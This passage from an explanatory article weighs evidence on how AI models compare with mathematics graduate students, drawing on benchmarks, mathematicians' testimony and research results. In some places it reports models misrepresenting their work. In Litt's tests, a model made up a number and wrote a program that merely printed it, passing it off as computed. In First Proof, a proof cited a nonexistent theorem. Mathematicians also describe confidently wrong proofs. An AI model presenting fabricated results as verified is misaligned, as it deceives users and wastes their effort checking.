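| Claude Opus 5 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 |

Small differences between the top scores are weak evidence that one model is better. GPT-6 Astra solved ten questions that Claude Opus 5.5 missed, and missed four that Claude Opus 5.5 solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. GPT-6 Astra also solved 17 questions that Claude Fable 5.1 missed, and missed five that Claude Fable 5.1 solved. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time, so that difference is probably real.

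Four questions went unsolved by all nine of these configurations, but weaker models had solved two of the four in May, when they had 20 attempts at each question. Only one question remains unsolved across all stages.

Some of the improvement since May may come from exposure to the material. The questions, but not their answers, became public in June, before any of the models in the September test came out. Several questions also rely on recent papers that may now be in training data. The benchmark has no student scores, so it can't directly show how these models compare with graduate students. Few students could answer many of the questions in one sitting, though, because 36 of the 100 involve algebraic geometry, 18 involve matroid theory, and most assume that the solver already knows the research behind them.

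## Reading mathematicians' judgements of o1 and o3-class models

Mathematicians who have supervised PhD students and used the models can compare the two without a shared test. But most of these comparisons come from a few conversations with a model, and journalists tend to quote only the most memorable line, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the mathematician tried.

### Tao's tests of o1

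The best-known comparison comes from Terence Tao of UCLA, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. In September 2024 he posted on the social network Mastodon about several experiments with o1. He had early access to a prototype, so his results may not apply exactly to o1-preview or the finished o1.

- **Finding a theorem.** Tao asked a vaguely worded question that a known result, Cramér's theorem, answers. An earlier GPT model had mentioned some relevant concepts but made up the details. o1 identified the theorem and gave "a perfectly satisfactory answer".
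- **Solving a hard problem.** Tao then set a challenging problem in complex analysis, the calculus of complex numbers. o1 could reach a correct and well-written solution, but only with "a lot of hints and prodding". It didn't find the key ideas itself, and it made some non-trivial mistakes.
- **Planning a formal proof.** Tao asked o1 to start translating a result about prime numbers into Lean. It had to split the result into smaller statements and write each one in Lean, without proving them. The split was sensible, but the code contained several mistakes. Tao thought that o1 lacked up-to-date information about Lean.
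- **Answering a researcher's question.** Tao also gave o1 a question from MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's research questions. The answer was perfect, although he warned that the MathOverflow page could have been in the training data.

Tao based his comparison of o1 with a student only on the complex analysis problem, where he wrote that the experience was like "trying to advise a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Someone who had seen only his first and last experiments would have thought much more highly of o1. Willison (2024) quotes the passage as it stood on 15 September, including Tao's next remark that earlier models had been closer to an "actually incompetent" student.

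Tao was describing what it was like to supervise o1, and in a later interview, reprinted by the UCLA Faculty Association, he explained how much supervision it needed. He said o1 ignored his first hint and tried something else, which failed. When he pointed this out, it apologised and followed his instructions reasonably well, then got stuck again. It could do the routine steps, but Tao found it "very unimaginative".

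Tao could give these hints because he already knew how to solve the problem. A student working alone with o1 might not have noticed its wrong turns, and would probably not have reached a valid solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how o1 performed with an expert's guidance than of what it could do on its own.

### How Tao narrowed the comparison

Tao later added the words "static simulation of a" before "graduate student" in his post. Such a simulation could imitate a student's work at one moment, but it wouldn't learn from the experience.

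He also published a longer correction, in which he apologised for implying that a single fixed level of "competence" could describe a graduate student. He wrote that helping with an existing research project is a relatively minor part of graduate study, and that a student who is weak at it but creative or independent may become a more successful mathematician than one who does assigned technical tasks well. He added that students grow over the course of their studies in a way that an individual model does not.

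In this correction, Tao withdrew the suggested ranking of students but none of his observations about o1. He kept the comparison for a narrower purpose in the Atlantic interview *We're Entering Uncharted Territory for Math* (Wong, 2024). When Wong suggested that o1 was a mediocre or incompetent research assistant, Tao agreed that it was equivalent "in terms of serving as that kind of an assistant". This is claim (d), usefulness to a professor, and isn't evidence of how o1 would score in a qualifying exam. Tao never said how o1 compared with the average student.

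### Tao's forecast and his view in 2026

Tao also predicted in his original post that it might take only "one or two further iterations", along with better links to other mathematical software, to reach the level of a "competent graduate student". At that point, he could see the tool being of significant use in research.

Tao was still cautious three months later. OpenAI's *The Future of Math with o1 Reasoning* (2025) records an event on 3 December 2024 at which he described pairing a language model with Lean. The model writes a proof, Lean reports any errors, and the model tries again. Tao said this could produce short proofs at about the level of an undergraduate homework assignment, but was "definitely not at the point" where someone could ask a high-level question and get a huge proof.

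This judgement sounds much less impressive than a comparison to even a mediocre graduate student, but the two are compatible. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is right, whereas Tao could correct o1's mistakes in conversation. Tao made this less favourable judgement at an event hosted by OpenAI, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating the models' abilities to please his hosts.

By March 2026 Tao was much more positive. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports a talk in which he called AI "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because it now "saves more time than it wastes". He was using it to search the literature, write code, make figures, run calculations and test whether an approach was worth pursuing. He still regarded the models as useful assistants rather than peers.

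"Saves more time than it wastes" is a fairly low standard. Suppose a right answer saves a mathematician an hour and checking any answer takes 10 minutes. The model then saves time overall if it is right more than one time in six. If checking takes 30 minutes, as it might for a student, the model has to be right more than half the time.

The write-up also needs careful reading because OpenAI published it and would have had little reason to promote a talk that reached an unfavourable verdict. It puts Tao's 2024 remark about a graduate student just before his new one and describes the verdict as now "much warmer". This could suggest that Tao now rates the models above such a student, but the write-up reports no new comparison with students. It isn't purely promotional, though, since it includes Tao's warning that AI can produce polished arguments that hide a weak step.

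Tao's forecast of "one or two" iterations was probably a little optimistic, but it is difficult to score because he didn't define an "iteration" or a "competent" student. The models became significantly useful to him within 18 months, but OpenAI had released several generations of models by then. Some people thought the first major step after o1 was small. Greg Burnham, who was testing models on mathematics at the time, called o3 and o4-mini "an incremental step forward".

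### Ono and He on o4-mini

The most enthusiastic comparisons for an o3-class model come from a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes how thirty mathematicians spent two days trying to write problems for Tier 4 of FrontierMath that they could solve but o4-mini couldn't. Each problem the model failed to solve earned its author $7,500.

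Ken Ono, a number theorist then at the University of Virginia, gave o4-mini what he called "a good Ph.D.-level problem" that experts would recognise as an open question. The model spent about two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version of the problem, and gave a correct answer after about ten minutes overall. Ono said he had never seen a model reason like that.

Another participant, Yang Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, compared o4-mini with "a very, very good graduate student" and added that it did even more than such a student would. Ono made a stronger claim, saying that in some ways the models were "already outperforming most of our best graduate students in the world".

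There are several reasons not to take this as a measurement:

- The article describes one striking success in detail and says that the group eventually found ten problems that defeated o4-mini. It doesn't say how many problems o4-mini solved, so readers can't work out a success rate.
- Ono's problem had a number as its answer, so o4-mini may have got it right without a full argument. A participant in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* passes on the same caution about such problems from Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto.
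- The problem probably wasn't open in the usual sense, since participants were supposed to set problems they could solve, and Ono knew that the answer was correct.

Later Tier 4 scores can't settle the question either. By the time Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4, all the models it had tested had solved only three of the 48 Tier 4 problems between them. This is weaker evidence against Ono than it appears, because the organisers had paid for problems that o4-mini couldn't solve, which largely guaranteed that o4-mini would score low.

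Scientific American's page has no correction notice, although its opening has changed slightly since New Savanna's *And the math came tumbling down. o4-mini stuns mathematicians with its prowess* (2025) quoted it. The article wrongly describes the early FrontierMath scores of under 2% as results for "traditional" language models that couldn't reason, since the models tested included o1-preview, a reasoning model.

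Ono's later account is more modest. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), he recalled that o4-mini might get a research-level problem wrong, but "it said the right things and it knew the right papers". He said it would take three or four months, or perhaps a year, to have a conversation at that level with a beginning graduate student. This compares o4-mini's knowledge with a beginner's, rather than claiming that it outperforms the best students in the world. It's also easier to believe, because a new student can't have read much of the literature.

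Ono has advised 35 PhD students, so he knows what beginners are like. He also has a financial interest in AI. He was a freelance consultant for Epoch AI at the time of the Berkeley meeting, and he owns shares in Axiom Math, a start-up that builds AI tools for checking proofs. Physics Today first reported that he had no equity in Axiom, but corrected this on 1 May 2026. He joined Axiom after his remarks about o4-mini, so the job can't explain his reaction that weekend, but it is relevant to what he has said since.

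### Litt's tests of o3 and o4-mini

Litt tried o3 and o4-mini shortly after their release in April 2025 and posted his impressions online. He used a wide range of tasks from his own work:

| Task | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Problems from an exam he was giving that day and from his homework sets | Very good, despite some bluffing in proofs |
| Finding a matrix with an unusual combination of properties | A correct example |
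| Commenting on his latest paper | Several invented results, and wrong outlines of arguments |
| Proving a few basic lemmas for a paper he was writing | Fatal flaws in every proof |
| Proving a standard fact about representations of finite groups | No correct proof, even though one is easy to find online |
| Sketching a well-known proof by the mathematician Nicholas Katz | Often misstated the theorem, and never summarised the proof correctly |

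Litt thought the exam answers would certainly have passed and might have earned an A. He said that o1 and o3-mini had also done very well on such problems. Yet the same models couldn't prove lemmas he considered basic in a paper he understood completely. This is good evidence that success in coursework didn't carry over to research, because one person judged both kinds of work at about the same time.

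Tools helped with the matrix question. Litt asked for a 2×2 matrix of whole numbers that is diagonalizable over the rational numbers and modulo every prime, but not over the whole numbers. A matrix is diagonalizable if a change of coordinates turns it into one with zeros off the diagonal. One such matrix has rows (0, 2) and (0, 4), so a program that tries small numbers will find an example quickly. Other models typically gave false proofs that no such matrix exists.

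Tools could also make a bad answer look better. When Litt asked about the number of lines on a random cubic surface, the model identified the right approach but then made up a number. It wrote a program that did little more than print that number, and presented the number as a computed result.

Litt's tests have limitations too. He said at the start that he was testing both o3 and o4-mini at its high setting, but he didn't always say which one had produced an answer. He thought o4-mini was slightly better, but he wasn't confident. He also tried only a few examples of each task.

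### What mathematicians notice that scores miss

A final-answer test gives zero to both a made-up number and an honest "I don't know", but readers can tell them apart in Litt's account. Mathematicians can also judge tasks that have no answer key, such as commenting on a paper.

Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* lets readers directly compare a model's benchmark scores with mathematicians' judgements of it. Grok 4 came out after the first o3-class models, but the two mathematicians who tested it, Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki, considered it on par with o4-mini at its high setting. Grok 4 scored 12% and 14% in two runs on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, behind only o4-mini among the models Epoch AI had run.

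Panova and Naskręcki nevertheless judged its proofs inadequate for research. Naskręcki called its reasoning "full of gaps" and said a convincing but incorrect proof could seriously sidetrack a mathematician. Panova said people are often more upfront when they don't have the answer. On one problem from her research, Grok 4 found formulas that even experts might not know, then miscalculated the final result.

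Both mathematicians were very impressed by the model's literature search. Naskręcki thought its explanation of one advanced calculation would be a great starting point for someone new to research. An exam score would not show either this strength or the weakness in its proofs. xAI paid for the evaluation, but Epoch AI kept editorial control, and the criticism of the proofs suggests that Epoch AI used that control.

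Sometimes testimony and scores seem to disagree because they describe different versions of a model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes trying o3-mini, at its high setting, on school competition problems. The writer thought it did somewhat worse than he had in ninth grade, and he didn't know of any recent IMO problem it could solve. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's score of 32% for o3-mini on FrontierMath.

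But a member of Epoch AI's staff, writing in an online discussion, was fairly sure that the public had no way to get such high performance from the model. This person had the full record of the model's reasoning in the high-scoring run, which was extremely long, and said o3-mini did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and backtracking. The results on the competition problems and the 32% score therefore probably came from quite different set-ups.

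Mathematicians agreed much more about what o3-class models did than about which students to compare them with. Litt, Panova, Naskręcki and He all noticed confident arguments that were wrong or that people might trust too much. Yang-Hui He said that o4-mini had "mastered proof by intimidation", and Panova used nearly the same phrase for Grok 4. They work in different fields and had different reasons for testing the models, so this weakness was probably real and common. Their overall comparisons are less reliable because they vary widely, from judging the models inadequate for research to judging them better than the best students.

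Mathematicians' testimony is weakest on how much the models help them. In a January 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt said that people were probably misreporting this, because a new tool is fun to use and few people run rigorous tests. He doubted that better literature search added more than "a percent or two" to mathematicians' productivity. But he hadn't measured this either, and he described another of his comparisons as "just based on vibes".

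### Questions to ask about an expert's judgement

These cases suggest seven questions to ask about any such judgement:

- What task did the expert set?
- How much help did the model get?
- How many times did the expert try?
- Which students did the expert have in mind?
- Which field of mathematics was it?
- When did the test take place, and with which model?
- What did the expert, or whoever published the judgement, stand to gain?

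Some quotations describe the difficulty of a benchmark's problems rather than a model's performance. When FrontierMath launched in November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues published comments from two Fields medallists, Tao and Timothy Gowers, who had looked at some of the research-level problems. Tao called them "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term they could be solved only by an expert in the area or by a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with AI and algebra software. Gowers said the problems weren't really in his area and he had no idea how to solve them.

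It would be a mistake to combine these comments with o3's later score of 25% and conclude that o3 was better at mathematics than a Fields medallist. Neither man was taking a test, and nobody has shown that o3 solved the problems they saw. Gowers's comment is better evidence of how specialised mathematics is. (His own test of a model, in 2026, involved a far stronger one.)

The number of tries matters because most testers use only a few problems. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 60% of the time. If two mathematicians each try one such problem, there is a 48% chance that one sees a success and the other a failure. They could then publish opposite opinions of the model without either making a mistake.

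Experts rarely have average students in mind when they compare a model to graduate students. Tao teaches at UCLA, which has a strong mathematics department, so a student he considers mediocre could be above average among all PhD students. Professors also mainly supervise research by students who have already passed their qualifying exams. o1 could therefore match Tao's idea of a mediocre student and still be a better research assistant than the average PhD student, but he gave too little detail to tell.

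The comparison also depends on whether the imagined student knows as much as the model. Litt said in January 2026 that a graduate student who knew everything the models knew about algebraic geometry or number theory would be able to reason much better than they did. No such student exists, whereas Ono compared o4-mini with a real beginner, who knows far less than the model. A model with enormous knowledge and fairly weak reasoning could do better than Ono's student and worse than Litt's, so the two men disagree less than they seem to.

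Litt also warned that a judgement in one field may not apply to another. He thought the models were better than he was at proving inequalities, where writing code often helps, but "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. He suspected that OpenAI's experts in optimization had created a lot of training data for their field. If so, a professor of optimization and a professor of algebraic geometry could honestly give very different accounts of the same model.

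Such judgements can also go out of date within months. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved all but nine of the Leipzig questions, so it had solved at least 27 of the 36 that involve algebraic geometry. This doesn't show that it can prove theorems in the way Litt wanted, but it is a good reason not to assume that his January comments about algebraic geometry still apply to the models of late 2026.

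## Going from set problems to research results

Since a PhD thesis has to be original, scores on questions with known answers can't show that a model does thesis-level work. The most direct evidence is a new theorem. To judge one, readers need to know who chose the problem, what others had already proved, how much help the model had, and who checked the proof. They also need to know how many other problems the model failed to solve, which is often the hardest to find out.

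### A first question about sumsets

Timothy Gowers gave ChatGPT 5.5 Pro several questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson, in a test he published on 8 May 2026. He described his prompts, timed the answers and included an assessment by a student whose work the model had extended, so readers can see quite precisely what the model contributed.

The questions are about sumsets. The sumset of a set A of whole numbers, written A + A, consists of every sum of two members of A, including a member added to itself. If A is {0, 1, 2}, the sumset is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, which has five members. If A is {0, 1, 3}, the sumset is {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6}, which has six. Six is the maximum for three numbers, because there are only six pairs to add. A set of any size that reaches its maximum, so that no two pairs have the same sum, is called a Sidon set.

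A set of k numbers has a sumset with between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 members, and every size in that range is possible. For k = 4, the sizes run from 7 to 10:

| Set | Size of its sumset |
| --- | --- |
| {0, 1, 2, 3} | 7 |
| {0, 1, 2, 4} | 8 |
| {0, 1, 2, 5} | 9 |
| {0, 1, 4, 6} (a Sidon set) | 10 |

Nathanson had proved that the numbers from 0 to 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce every possible sumset size, and asked whether smaller numbers would be enough. Gowers thinks Nathanson's proof in effect combines a Sidon set with a run of evenly spaced numbers. The Sidon set produces many different sums and the run produces few, so changing the mix changes the size of the sumset. One additional number allows fine adjustments.

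The Sidon set in that proof consists of powers of 2, and the first ten of these reach 512. But {0, 1, 6, 10, 23, 26, 34, 41, 53, 55} is also a Sidon set with ten members, and its largest number is only 55. Mathematicians have long known how to build k-member Sidon sets whose largest number grows roughly like k² instead of 2ᵏ. ChatGPT used one of these in place of the powers of 2, which turned Nathanson's exponential bound into a quadratic one.

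No bound can grow more slowly than that. If the largest number in a Sidon set of k numbers is N, all its sums lie between 0 and 2N. There are k(k + 1)/2 different sums, so N must be at least about k²/4.

ChatGPT took 17 minutes and 5 seconds to find this argument and 2 minutes and 23 seconds to rewrite it as a preprint, which Gowers checked. It then easily solved a variant in which a number can't be added to itself. These are respectable first results for a beginner, but the main step was to replace a known ingredient with a better one that was also known.

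### The general case and the model's new idea

Gowers then asked what ChatGPT could do with sums of h numbers instead of two. This is harder because the set of sums can't have certain sizes. For example, adding three members of a three-number set, with repeats allowed, can produce 7, 9 or 10 different sums, but never 8. Nobody has a complete list of the possible sizes.

Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had worked out exactly which sizes are possible when k is large enough for a given h, as part of a summer research programme for undergraduates. His constructions implied a bound exponential in k, and ChatGPT's task was to improve it.

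| What Gowers asked for | Time taken | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A better bound | 16 min 41 s | A bound exponential in slightly more than √k, instead of in k |
| A preprint of that result | 47 min 39 s | Rajagopal thought it looked correct |
| A bound polynomial in k | 13 min 33 s | An argument with a couple of technical statements left to check |
| A check of those statements | 9 min 12 s | ChatGPT reported that it had checked them |
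| A preprint of the new result | 31 min 40 s | Rajagopal judged it almost certainly correct |

The whole exchange on the general case took just under two hours of computing. Gowers said his mathematical input was zero. ChatGPT and Rajagopal had both already speculated about how to get a polynomial bound, so even the idea of trying for one wasn't a hint from him.

Rajagopal's method needed sets with a controlled number of coincidences among their sums. Take {0, 1, 4, 16, 64} and add four members at a time. There are exactly three coincidences:

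- 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0
- 4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0
- 16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64 + 0 + 0 + 0

Each number has to be four times the one before, so the numbers grow exponentially as the set gets longer.

ChatGPT broke this chain into separate pairs. It took a list of numbers u₁, u₂, u₃, … that has no coincidences of its own, then added 4u₁, 4u₂, 4u₃, … to the set. Each pair supplies one coincidence, because u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0. This set has about half as many coincidences as Rajagopal's, which is enough. The numbers no longer have to keep growing by a factor of four, and constructions dating back to 1938 supply suitable lists whose numbers grow only polynomially.

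Rajagopal called the first improvement "a routine modification of my work". He found the second "quite impressive" because the idea behind it was "original and clever", and said he would have been very proud to come up with it after a week or two of thought. But he pointed out that the rest of ChatGPT's proof closely follows his own.

The new bound is polynomial, but it leaves plenty for a student to improve. Rajagopal worked out that it is at most about k to the power 10h³. For h = 3 that is k²⁷⁰, while the only known lower bound grows like k³.

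### What Gowers's verdict covers

Gowers was referring to this general result when he said, as mentioned earlier, that ChatGPT had produced a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD. He thought it was a non-trivial extension of Rajagopal's ideas, but not an amazing result, because it relied so heavily on them. His assessment seems fair, but it applies to a chapter, not a whole thesis.

Most theses rely on earlier work, so doing the same doesn't disqualify ChatGPT's result. But it does affect what we can conclude about the model, because ChatGPT started from a paper that had already identified which sets to build and how to combine them. Rajagopal, who had not yet started a PhD, did the harder job of creating that framework.

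Gowers also gave the model help similar to what a PhD adviser gives a student. He chose a paper whose questions were likely to be manageable, told the model when to go further, and got the proof to the person best able to check it. Someone without his experience might have chosen a hopeless problem or believed a wrong proof.

Gowers also cautioned that people in combinatorics often start with a question and reason back from it, while in other areas they may start with some related ideas and see where they lead. The second approach requires a sense of which observations are interesting, and he didn't know how well language models would do at it.

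By August Gowers had more evidence. He wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* just after OpenAI had announced solutions to ten major problems. He hadn't necessarily expected to see one of them, a combinatorics problem, solved in his lifetime. Another, judging from talks he had attended, was among the most important unsolved problems in group theory. Models' successes were therefore no longer confined to combinatorics, although solving a well-defined problem in group theory doesn't show that a model can develop a theory there.

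### First Proof in February 2026

Gowers's account covers a few related questions from one paper. In early 2026, a group of mathematicians set up the First Proof project to test models on research questions from many fields. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research. They had proved the answers but not published them, so no model could have found the proofs online. They kept the answers encrypted for a week while people tried the questions.

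Anyone could enter, and entrants ran their own models. The organisers did not grade the proofs or check how independently the models had worked. Mathematicians discussed the submissions online and reached an informal consensus, so there is no official count of what each system solved, only the overall figure of more than half.

According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company ran an internal model on all ten problems, at least a couple of which had been open for years before their authors solved them. OpenAI described its supervision as "limited", but staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes this guidance as strictly against the project's rules. It also quotes a report that several other submissions seemed to come from week-long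 dialogues that mathematicians had checked.

A suggestion to retry a strategy can help a model a great deal. If a model has ten plausible approaches to a problem and only one works, a mathematician who can see which attempt was making progress may spare it most of the search without contributing a line of the proof. The February results are good evidence that models and people together could prove new research-level statements, but much weaker evidence of what a model could do alone.

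### The June 2026 round

The organisers fixed most of these flaws in the next round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems from specialists in fields such as geometry, probability and algebra. Each had an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers ran every system themselves, allowing one attempt of up to 24 hours and no human help.

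The study tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, programs that call one or more models many times and check or combine the results. Thirty expert referees graded the proofs, which were labelled with animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Each proof had two or three referees. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. A mathematical gap counted as minor only if the referee was confident that an expert could fix it without further review.

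| System | Main model | Problems passed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | – | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because of a technical failure at OpenAI. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved that problem on its own, so the organisers found it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved it too. This is presumably why Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best result as "six or seven" out of ten. Between them, the four systems passed seven problems.

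The problems' authors also recorded in advance how hard they thought each problem was, or how long it had taken them:

| Problem | Authors' account of the difficulty | Systems that passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Computability theory | Several days | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Fairly quick for a good graduate student who knows a related proof, perhaps years otherwise | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
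| 3. Discrete probability | Hard to judge, but more a "nice note" than a breakthrough | ProofCouncil |
| 4. Metric geometry | About two weeks, at a third of the author's working time | None |
| 5. Random differential equations | Four to five weeks for a team with the right mix of skills | ProofCouncil |
| 6. Lattice theory | Four to five months, including work on a wider conjecture | UCLA, ChatGPT |
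| 7. Combinatorial topology | A few hours | All four |
| 8. Matroid theory | Within reach of an advanced graduate student in the area | None |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not too long, given a result from one author's PhD | ProofCouncil, UCLA, ChatGPT |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong third- or fourth-year student in the subfield | None |

Difficulty for people was a poor guide to difficulty for the models. Problem 6 came out of months of serious work by two specialists, yet ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. No system passed problem 8 or problem 10, the two aimed most directly at specialist graduate students. On problem 8, ChatGPT's proof had only a vague paragraph for the most important step.

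Earlier literature explains some successes. Problem 2's author had already published a solution to a closely related conjecture, and all three systems that passed translated that proof into the new setting. Others were more original. On problem 5, ProofCouncil used a different approach from the authors' and proved a stronger intermediate result, which impressed the referees.

Problem 4 shows why expert grading matters. ChatGPT cited a theorem from one of the author's papers that was essentially the statement it had to prove, then deduced the answer in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, but a non-specialist could easily have accepted the proof.

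### Whether the models had finished graduate school

The June round was a much better test than February's, but no students took it, so it didn't compare models with average students. The authors are specialists who set problems from their own research, and even their remarks about graduate students refer to those in the same subfield.

An average PhD student with 24 hours for all ten problems would probably have solved at most one, most likely problem 7, which needs less background than the others. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five, so it would clearly have beaten that student. But a good fourth-year student who specialised in von Neumann algebras and had three weeks for problem 10 would probably have done better on it than the model. Both comparisons are fair. The first corresponds to the total scores in the earlier example with three specialised students, and the second to the own-field scores.

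Nature correctly reported that the models hadn't matched the problem-solving skills of top mathematicians, but that is a much higher standard, which nearly every mathematics PhD student would also fail to meet.

Taken literally, Quanta Magazine's description of February as "arguably the moment they finished graduate school" was premature, because humans helped and there was no formal grading. Even a perfect score would have covered only ten separate statements, each with a proof of at most five pages, whereas a student finishing a PhD has usually spent years on a connected set of results.

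The case for the line became stronger in October. In a third round, First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. This time a wrong answer could earn a negative score, so systems had a reason to leave a problem blank. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists the number of correct answers for each system, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gives the underlying models:

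| System | Main models | Correct out of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra and others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with five left blank |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total, less than a third of what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's had cost in June. Every problem was solved by at least one system. MerLean had access to GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, so adding a harness does not necessarily improve a model's results.

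OpenAI's models rose from five solved problems in June to seven, but the problems were different, so the rise could partly be luck. Even so, few PhD students at any stage could solve seven research problems in seven different areas. The best models of October 2026 were far better than the average student at short, self-contained research problems.

### From thesis chapters to famous open problems

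First Proof's problems had known answers, even though the models couldn't look them up. During 2026, models also solved problems that nobody had solved, and some of these were famous:

- On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry posed by Paul Erdős.
- On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he had found using Claude Fable 5.
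- On 1 August, OpenAI announced the ten results that Gowers wrote about.
- On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems.
- On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's October release had already included a strong partial result. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes it as ruling out zeros in a quarter of the region where they could still have been.

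Alpöge's full proof, 17 million lines of Lean, came about six weeks later. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result far exceeds what anyone expects of a thesis. Alpöge had guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

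Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 October results, or 21%, so it would be wrong to dismiss these results as lucky searches for counterexamples. A model can find a counterexample by guessing until one object breaks a rule, whereas a proof has to cover every case. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* makes this distinction, but also quotes Gowers's view that models "can find proofs of difficult statements as well".

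Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls results like these an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. The results show that a model can sometimes make such contributions, but not how often it does.

### FrontierMath Erdős

To measure how often models solve open problems, someone has to choose the problems before the models try them. Adamczewski and Bloom did this in *FrontierMath Erdős* with 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, picked them from 652 open ones for their interest and apparent difficulty. He judged that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

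Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean without human guidance or internet access, although it could consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for a score of 3%. Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none.

The budget affected that score. In one run, GPT-6 Astra also disproved the conjecture in the first problem on Bloom's website, which Erdős posed in 1931 and called "perhaps my first serious problem". The problem is how small the largest number in a set can be if every selection of its members has a different total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed fraction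 of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra showed that no such fraction exists.

That solution cost $405, over the $300 limit, so it earned no credit. The limit is reasonable for comparing models, but here it excluded a result that many mathematicians would be glad to have in their careers.

Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets. These cost more than $220,000 and brought the total to five solved conjectures. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the five on every attempt, but two others only once in three attempts. Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after 172 completed attempts. Extra attempts helped with a few problems, but most seemed too hard for that model at those budgets.

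The Lean requirement probably lowers the scores. A model may find a correct argument that relies on a standard theorem missing from Lean's library, then use up its budget proving that theorem in Lean. The 3% is best read as the share of these problems that GPT-6 Astra could both solve and formalise for $300.

### How both results can be true

A model can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis while other models, or even the same one, fail on nearly all of a list of less famous problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, building on a lecture by Tao, explain several ways in which announced successes differ from a test like theirs:

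| | Announced successes | FrontierMath Erdős |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | Often undisclosed | 68, chosen in advance |
| Failures | Rarely announced | All counted |
| Cost | Often undisclosed | At most $300 per problem |
| Human guidance | Often unclear | None |
| Comparison between models | Different problems | Same problems and budget |

Without a list of failures, announced solutions are "a numerator without a denominator". Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 famous problems. It will solve about ten, and the announcement will make the model sound able to solve almost anything. But on a test of 68 equally difficult problems, it has about a 50% chance of solving none.

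The October release is unusual because the number of problems attempted is public. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its model, so the 372 with results make up about 9%. About 63% of those results are full solutions, or roughly 6% of all the problems posed. That isn't very far from GPT-6 Astra's 3%, although the problems and the budgets were different. The release sounds far more impressive than the benchmark score mainly because it drew on about 4,000 problems, while the benchmark has 68.

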